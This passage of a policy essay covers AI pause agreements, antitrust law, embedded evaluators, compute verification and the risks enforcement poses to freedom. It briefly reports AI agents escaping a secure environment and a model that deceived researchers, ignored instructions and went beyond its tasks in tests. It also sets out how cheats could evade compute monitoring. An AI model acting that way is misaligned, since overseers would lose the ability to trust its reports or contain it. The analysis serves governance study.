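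*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that in a joint pause, competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release certain products. Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits of a pause, it might not count safety as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition produces better results.

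Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never done business with them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that the company could face years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government chose not to sue.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and alert other developers. The others would then stop work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme and a law that would require companies to pause.

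| How companies would pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| All promise each other to pause | High, possibly illegal automatically | A court could treat it as a plain limit on output |
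| A law requires all of them to stop at set thresholds | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

Companies would trust a pause more if it included firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these terms would also increase their legal risk by helping a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Even if the companies are in a trust dilemma, the law might forbid the kind of promise that would get them out of it.

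### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of the subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their evidence includes the executives' endorsements of the essay on the day it appeared and the employees' statement from July.

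The plaintiffs object to rivals holding back together, which they call a "shortcut", instead of each taking responsibility for its own models (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also cites safety, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern it.

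The case is hard to prove because an antitrust plaintiff must show that the companies agreed to something, and several executives praising the same essay isn't the same as agreeing on a pace. Leicht's complaint that the industry hadn't defined a standard helps the companies' defence. But the lawsuit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. It was filed before the companies had announced any common limit, so their lawyers can expect a stronger claim if they announce one.

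### Should companies get an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The argument for this is that legal uncertainty can deter useful cooperation even if a court would eventually approve it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that companies could also reduce the danger by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but may avoid doing so for fear of an investigation. An essay in Lawfare suggests that Congress create a legal safe harbour for such work, perhaps modelled on the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

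Congress might not have to act first. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, have opened a public inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and several commenters have asked them to protect work on AI safety. The agencies could issue new guidance explaining when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. But private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

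Opponents of an antitrust exemption see a danger in letting some of the world's richest companies decide together how good their products should be. The companies could use safety as a reason to avoid expensive competition, or write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would grant such an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the companies' request as "a ruse" and calls for properly structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

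Altman's response to Amodei partly supports the opponents. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start building confidence in its safety. He is right about much of this, because a company can let evaluators in, publish its safety research, delay its own model or reveal how fast it is progressing without promising its competitors anything. The lack of an exemption is a poor excuse for not doing these things.

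Antitrust law is a better excuse for not agreeing on a shared limit, but an exemption for such agreements would also be the easiest to abuse. Under Musk's proposal, for example, competitors would review each other's unreleased models. They might find dangers that officials would miss, but they would also learn their rivals' plans and could try to delay them. Any exemption would be safer if it covered only named subjects, expired after a fixed time and required the companies to keep records that the government could inspect. A law setting the same limit for everyone would be better still, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

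### A promise that depends on other people

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to pause, but only if other developers did too. That offer would be easy to make without expecting to act on it, because the condition is so hard to meet.

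A conditional pledge would give individual researchers a similar way to act. Each would promise to stop work that makes frontier models more capable, but only if an agreed number of researchers at competing companies promised the same. Nobody would have to stop until the pledge reached that number, which addresses the fear of acting alone. Researchers would lose nothing by signing early, and no company would lose its researchers while its rivals kept theirs. The organisers could also keep names secret until the pledge took effect, which might encourage more people to join, given that almost a quarter of the first signatories to the July statement were anonymous.

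The threshold would have to apply to each company separately, or a pledge with many names from Anthropic and few from Google could hurt only Anthropic. Judging by the July statement, companies might be far from reaching it. If the pledge required half of all staff, Google would need about 26 times as many signers as it had on the July statement by the first evening. Those signers would also be risking their jobs, whereas the July statement asked the government to develop tools. A threshold limited to leading researchers would be easier to reach, and those are the people a company would find hardest to replace.

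People could also break the pledge once it took effect. A company could replace those who kept it, and it would need fewer researchers as AI took over more of the work. Researchers probably have more power to slow the race now than they will in a year or two, which is a reason to organise a pledge before anyone is sure it is needed.

### What outside evaluators gained

Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of companies changing their behaviour after the September calls. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they could watch how a developer worked instead of testing only the models it chose to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea within days and settled the terms over the next two months.

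In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI followed in November with assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

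| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, plus others with less access | Four organisations |
| Access | Like an employee's, for the METR staff | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports | Independent, but the company can request delays |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger, although OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations. A request to delay publication could matter a great deal if evaluators had found an urgent problem, because a rival or a legislature might not hear of it until the model was in use. The right to redact is reasonable for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but the public has to trust that a company isn't removing something merely embarrassing.

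These terms let outsiders see a company's work and give them some freedom to describe it, but neither announcement gave them the power to stop a training run. When Karpf objected to the comparison with bank examiners, he stressed that examiners are backed by a government. The companies also chose their evaluators and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Even so, the arrangement would help a future agreement. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that wants to know whether a rival has slowed down has more reason to believe METR than a press release.

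### What the companies delayed

OpenAI has the most examples of halted work. After the Hugging Face incident, it suspended some training for two weeks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had also deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the attack. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training a second time.

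Days later OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

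OpenAI took a concrete step when it canceled a major product just before launch. But it had already released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that month, and by December it had a newer Astra model, GPT-6.2, on the market. The cancellation also fits Huang's and Zuckerberg's view of the market almost as well as it fits Altman's call for pacing, because few customers would want an assistant that deceives them and uses their apps without permission. A company has much less commercial reason to hold back a dangerous model that pleases its users, or one that it uses only in its own laboratory.

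Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run until January is better evidence of deliberate pacing, because no reported accident forced it and it delays a model's development, not just its sale. But by most accounts Anthropic was leading the race, so the postponement shows only that a company in the lead will accept a delay of several weeks.

The US government has also held models back without a new law. Over the summer it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and it forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict who could use parts of it. Nolan describes these interventions as chaotic, with few rules and little transparency. They show that the government can stop a company quickly when it wants to, so the obstacle to a common pace is at least as much political as practical. But without clear rules, companies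 had little idea what would trigger the next intervention.

Each voluntary delay was a company's decision about its own models, and most followed an accident or a failed test. These delays suggest that developers will sometimes sacrifice speed for safety. They don't show whether a developer would keep waiting while a competitor took its customers, or whether two developers would keep to an agreed limit when one was close to a breakthrough.

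Anthropic's delay may provide some evidence on the first point. If a rival releases a much better model before January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to wait as planned. If OpenAI or Google postpones a comparable training run in response, that will be stronger evidence of their willingness to slow down than their endorsements in September were.

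## Could a slowdown be checked and enforced without sacrificing freedom?

Embedded evaluators can tell one American company whether another has slowed down, but they can't tell the US government what a Chinese laboratory is doing. The Chinese government also has little reason to believe evaluators chosen by American companies. A slowdown that binds both countries needs checks that work even when each government expects the other to cheat. Those checks would give someone new powers, over a few companies at first and perhaps later over anyone who owns a fast computer.

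### Why governments would start with chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of these to control. A big training run draws a lot of power, governments can block the sale of chips, and chips perform a countable number of operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives these as the reasons laws and treaty proposals so often rely on compute.

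Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If inspectors lost track of the chips, governments could halt production by closing a handful of factories.

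Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million, roughly. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these but might fail to account for around a million.

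### What inspectors could check

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but they think governments could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread a training run across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work.

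They divide the methods into four kinds. The table combines their assessment with Ansari's more recent ratings of individual devices.

| Method | What it can reveal | How ready it is | How a cheat might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside: satellites, spies, power and trade data | Large data centres, chip shipments, electricity use | In use now | Build small sites or disguise them |
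| People: inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Whether declared chips are present, and what staff know | Quick to set up | Mislead inspectors or frighten staff |
| Devices on the chip | Where it is, how many operations it performs, what code it runs | Location checks soon, reliable counting years away | Tamper with the chip, or use older ones |
| Devices elsewhere in the data centre | Traffic between chips, and so what work they are doing | Perhaps months to build, but unproven at scale | Add a cable or chips that nobody is monitoring |

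Outside observation can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing. If the owner cooperates, software that reads power use and network traffic can help. Such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work.

One way to check a slowdown would be to count operations inside the chip. One design would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across an Nvidia H100, taking up less than 1% of it. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and that it would take another four years to become widespread, so a project that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so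 China could never be sure that an American counter contained no back door, nor could the United States be sure of a Chinese one.

They are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, which can use older and simpler electronics that both sides can inspect or build together. Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre:

1. A device on the network cables turns the traffic into short codes. A code reveals nothing about the data, but China can't alter the data later without producing a different code.
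2. China delivers the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then test whether the work obeyed the rules.
4. The United States learns the result, and nobody on the American side sees the model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the device in the first step. Harack and colleagues think engineers might produce such hardware within months, but say that nobody knows what it would cost to install everywhere. It would also need cameras and inspectors to make sure no traffic bypassed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists more than 20 mechanisms and warns that a whole system is only as strong as its weakest part.

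Governments could test verification tools before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with export controls. For example, an auditor could direct a video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. This would help the United States catch smugglers even if no treaty followed.

### Sites that nobody declares

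Even a perfect monitor is useless in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus on controlling known data centres and give less attention to finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden data centres to become impossible before controlling known ones does.

The best evidence they cite is a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to spot data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts (MW), the power needed for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four below that size. Large sites need cooling towers, which look odd on a small building, while smaller sites can use the same equipment as a hospital or an office. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it tested data centres that nobody was trying to hide.

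How much this matters depends on the limit a treaty sets. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of the proposed limits, assuming each chip runs at half its theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| H100 chips | Power | What shows outside | 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | 10²⁵ (Sanders–Casar bill) | 10²⁷ (Aguirre's cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
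| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 3 weeks | 8 months | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning on a shipping container | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |

A cap of 10²⁷ is fairly easy to police, because only a huge site could exceed it within a year. The draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ is far harder to police, because one well-equipped shipping container could exceed it in eight months. A lower limit gives more protection against a dangerous model but requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

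Cheaters could also divide a large cluster among several small buildings. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and splitting the work usually slows training. But Harack and colleagues think it prudent to assume that this delay will become small.

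### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A limit on operations restricts the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a proxy for danger because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a rule based on danger itself. The proxy becomes less accurate every year as researchers learn to do more with the same computation.

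Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a fixed limit *L* will allow models as capable as those that would have needed *L* × 2^(*t*/*h*) operations at the start. The table applies the eight-month figure to a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

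| Years since the limit began | What 10²⁴ operations are now worth | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²¹ |

After five years, a developer could legally build a model that would have needed about 180 times as much computation at the start, with estimates ranging from 20 to 4,000 times. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limit to 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the level at which the draft treaty requires any approval. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft lets people keep outside a monitored site, could perform that many operations in eight days.

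These figures measure how well models predict text, so they are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. They also date from before AI began to speed up AI research, which could make progress faster. The draft treaty would ban certain research to slow that progress.

Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. Ansari lists several ways, including training an existing model further, teaching a small model to imitate a bigger one, and giving a finished model more computation each time someone uses it. A treaty that counted only the original training run would not cover any of these methods.

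### Persuading China to sign

China has much less compute than the United States. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's biggest, but in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

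A hidden Chinese site should be easier to find because its inefficient chips would give off more heat. But China's lag in computing power makes it harder to agree on the terms of a deal. A freeze on new data centres would keep China far behind, while a cap at the level of Colossus 2 would, for years, restrain only the United States.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the first of these problems. They think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both sides. The most obvious targets are China's supplies of chips and chipmaking equipment. The threat could give Beijing a reason to agree even if it cared little about losing control of AI, because refusing would no longer leave it free to race at full speed.

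The threat has to be believable, and recent American policy has made it less so. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. China can also retaliate. Earlier in 2025, the two countries rapidly added restrictions on each other before negotiating to roll them back.

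Throttling could also make verification harder. Inspectors can follow new chips because so few factories make them, but cutting China off from foreign suppliers gives it a strong reason to build its own factories. Muhammad Amir notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing the kind of phone chip the controls were meant to block. The threat therefore works best if it is brief and the United States clearly promises to lift the restrictions once China signs. If the United States used it for years without making that offer, it would look like an attempt to lock in American dominance, which is how Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

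### Making cheating a bad bet

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two governments could agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop if those signs appeared, without sharing values or settling how fast AI should move. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or a sudden jump in chip use. Development would slow before a model reached a dangerous capability, because by the time there was proof, it might be too late.

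Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating risky enough that obeying the pact is the better choice. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *P* if others catch it in time, which happens with probability *p*. On average, cheating leaves the government worse off when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *P*). If the loss equals the gain, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching it in time. If the loss is four times the gain, they need only a better than 20% chance. Late detection could be useless, because a government that had already built superintelligence might be able to ignore any penalty.

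Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force has no police, and its standards aren't a treaty, but its members assess one another and publicly list countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. A similar list for AI could deprive a country of chips and investment. It would put more pressure on a small country than on China or the United States.

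The larger difficulty is seeing the warning signs. Satellites can detect new construction, but not whether AI is doing more of a laboratory's research or deceiving its testers. Wagman's pact reduces the need for trust, but it would still need evaluators inside Chinese companies as well as American ones, or devices like those that Harack and colleagues describe.

Some experts doubt that Beijing would keep any such promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former American arms-control official, rates Beijing's willingness to make and obey strong commitments on AI safety as low. Amir thinks a pause would fail because neither side could confirm that the other had stopped, and says that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. He prefers rules that help a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as keeping humans in charge of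 lethal force and setting up emergency lines between governments. These rules are worth having, but they would not slow the race. Amir is also too pessimistic about inspection. Inspectors can count chips and measure how heavily they are used, even though nobody can tell whether a model is safe by looking at it.

### The order that shut down two models

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can stop an AI system when it already has power over the system's owner. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received an export-control directive from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model,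 including the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check their nationality immediately, even though the order didn't require a shutdown for Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

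The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Access returned the next day.

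So a government can take a leading model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, without a new law or a public hearing. This was possible because Anthropic is an American company that runs the models for its customers. The same order would have done little against a model already downloaded or a laboratory in China. As Anthropic describes it, the order also did not stop American staff from using the models internally or training the next one, and those activities matter more to the race than sales do.

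Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling the product. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The objection is sound, even though Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, because users lost access over evidence they couldn't see or challenge. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government wider early access to its models and a significant share of compute for testing and research. It didn't describe this as a condition, but after losing its best product for 18 days, it wasn't in a strong position to refuse.

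The order may also have led to more checks on ordinary people. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that developers and their customers now have to consider how to establish users' nationality. People might have to show a passport before using a chatbot.

### What enforcement could do to freedom

Bostrom made the strongest case for much wider surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and punishing them afterwards wouldn't save the cities they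 destroyed.

Bostrom argues that civilisation in such a world could survive only by stopping nearly every attempt in advance. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He presents this as what safety might require if humanity drew a black ball, and acknowledges that a tyrant could use the same system to stay in power.

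The argument works if superintelligence resembles a bomb that anyone can make at home. At present it doesn't, because nobody can train a frontier model at home. But each improvement in algorithms makes that a little more feasible, and a government that wanted more surveillance could claim it was possible long before it was.

Emergency powers also tend to last. The United States kept its atomic research secret during the Second World War, then made the secrecy permanent in a 1946 law that is still in force. In 1979 a judge relied on that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had used only unclassified material. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. A treaty restricting AI research could produce many such cases, because ideas about algorithms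 have far more peaceful uses than bomb designs. Two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would even track where AI researchers work.

Licences could also entrench the companies the public most wants to restrain. OpenAI and Google already have lawyers, security teams and large data centres that inspectors could visit. A university or a start-up might have to give up its own chips and rent time from one of them. Officials who decide who may train a model could favour their friends, and companies that depend on a licence might hesitate to criticise the government. A limit high enough to exempt small developers reduces this danger, so the very low limits in the draft treaty have another drawback.

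### How to keep inspectors within bounds

People who support enforcement reply that monitoring a few large sites isn't the same as monitoring citizens. For now, the number of large sites is small enough to support this argument. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though this is probably an undercount. The International Atomic Energy Agency already applies its checks at about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations without making many people feel less free.

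Unlike reactors, data centres hold people's messages, medical questions and business plans, so an inspector who could read everything on the chips would be able to spy on millions. The network codes and neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would protect citizens as well as state secrets. Inspectors would learn whether a company had broken the rules on training, but nothing about what its customers had written. Until such a system exists, inspectors could count chips and check power use without opening any files. They would learn less, but nobody's privacy would be at risk.

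Constitutions can limit inspectors too. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that free societies have always had to avoid both violent anarchy and an all-powerful state, and that they do so by making powers restrain each other. On this view, a treaty doesn't need a world police force, because the United States and China could check each other while courts and legislatures checked the inspectors.

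The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets international inspectors visit private factories, but if an American owner refuses a routine visit, the government must get a warrant from a judge. For a surprise inspection based on suspicion, the government needs probable cause and a criminal search warrant. An AI law could copy these rules. It could also forbid inspectors to pass personal data to the police, require them to publish how many sites they visited, and end their powers after a few years unless Congress voted to renew them.

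These safeguards have limits. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and legislatures often renew emergency powers with little debate. Chinese citizens couldn't rely on independent courts. These limits are a reason to prefer devices that never collect personal information over rules about what officials may do with it, because a later government could change the rules but couldn't recover data that nobody recorded.

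The same reasoning counts against putting a remote off-switch in every chip. Ansari describes one proposal in which a chip without a current licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari warns that whoever controlled the licences would have leverage that many states would find unacceptable, and a government could also use the licences against a newspaper or an opposition party. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would make abuse harder, but nobody has worked out the details. The switch is mostly unnecessary for large data centres, because on-site inspectors could cut the power.

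### How long a light touch would be enough

The least intrusive system would track new chips from the factory, inspect large data centres, protect whistleblowers, and use network devices that reveal only whether a company has obeyed the rules. It would leave ordinary users, most universities and most small companies alone. It could enforce a high limit such as Aguirre's, or Wenger's cap on the power of new data centres, but not the draft treaty's much lower limit.

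It would also stop working eventually. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the number of chips needed for a given result falls tenfold about every 27 months. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in a little over two years, which is at the edge of what satellites can reliably find. In about six and a half years, the chips needed would fit in a shipping container. At the fastest and slowest rates in their range, that would take roughly 4 or 12 years.

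As the necessary site shrinks, inspectors have to check many more places. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW, and a site of that size can't be told apart from millions of ordinary businesses by its electricity bill. The next step down is gaming computers. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics chips are already nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to regulate consumer chips or require manufacturers to limit their capabilities. Enforcement would then reach into people's homes, and Bostrom's argument would fully apply to AI.

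Tracking chips early would delay that point, because cheats would obtain fewer chips to hide. Slower progress in algorithms would also delay it, but governments could bring that about only by restricting research, which is itself a loss of freedom. A treaty could at least bar its inspectors from the start from ever entering homes or examining personal computers. If people could one day train a dangerous model on personal computers, governments would then have to seek new powers openly instead of stretching the ones they had been given for data centres.

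## How advanced AI could weaken democratic control and personal freedom

Sending inspectors to search homes for computers would threaten freedom, but a government that never tried to slow AI could threaten it too. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people are free only where the state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too weak can't keep order or protect anyone's rights, and nobody can restrain a state much stronger than society. They call these the absent and the despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.

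*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a state's power as its capacity to enforce its will, run its territory and collect taxes, and society's power as people's capacity to organise, hold the state to account and resist domination. Both can grow together, as they did in Britain in the 1830s. The government crushed riots by farm workers against machines and low wages. But the Factory Act of 1833 then regulated child labour and created inspectors, giving the state a new power that also protected families.

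*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AGI could upset the balance of power between state and society that protects freedom, in either direction. Officials could use it to monitor and control people far more closely. Alternatively, private groups could use it to hide money, invent identities and organise faster than officials could respond, until the state could no longer govern. Digital money has already shifted power in both directions. Electronic payments helped India shrink its black market, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options.

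A democracy could slide towards despotism if rulers stopped needing their citizens, a small group seized power, surveillance became cheap, or chatbots manipulated voters.

### When rulers no longer need citizens

The need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers has encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could end this dependence without any coup or sudden takeover by machines:

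1. AI does most work more cheaply than people, so income shifts from workers to the owners of AI.
2. The government lives on taxes from AI companies, and uses AI to run its offices, police and army.
3. Strikes and refusals to serve no longer hurt the government, so it loses little by ignoring citizens.
4. It cuts public services and civil liberties, although it may still hold elections.

No country has yet drawn most of its income from AI, so the closest evidence comes from states that depend on oil or minerals. Many of them neglect their people, and *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, predicts that states dependent on AI would do the same. But some resource-rich states have done much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since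 the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

The step from not needing citizens to neglecting them is therefore the weakest in the argument. One explanation for Oman's better record is that its rulers feared revolt and spent money to prevent it. AI might remove that fear by helping rulers detect and crush opposition early. Norway's example is more encouraging for democracies. It had stable elections, capable officials and a free press before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* cites 2019 research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

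Pensioners in rich democracies also do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This suggests elections can protect people without economic leverage. However, pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to retire. Norway still needs Norwegians to work and serve in its army, and gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. Nobody knows whether voting rights would survive if almost everyone lost their economic importance at once.

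Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that elites would share the wealth if machines did the work. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites shared wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Without that threat, they would have less reason to fund a basic income. AI companies would also gain leverage over the government, which would need their taxes to replace lost income tax just as more people needed welfare. Carvalho thinks cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken the companies but would not make workers necessary again. Carvalho presents this scenario as an unlikely extreme, whereas Kulveit and colleagues consider gradual disempowerment a substantial risk.

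Workers' shrinking share of American income seems to support the first step. Carvalho cites 2022 research that found the share had fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression.

The fall in labour's share is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because it came before companies widely adopted AI. Carvalho blames the move of manufacturing to China and attacks on unions. Kulveit and colleagues even describe labour's share as stable, at around 60% of the American economy for over a century. A new fall might not mean that AI was taking jobs either, because the AI boom could lower the share by raising chipmakers' profits.

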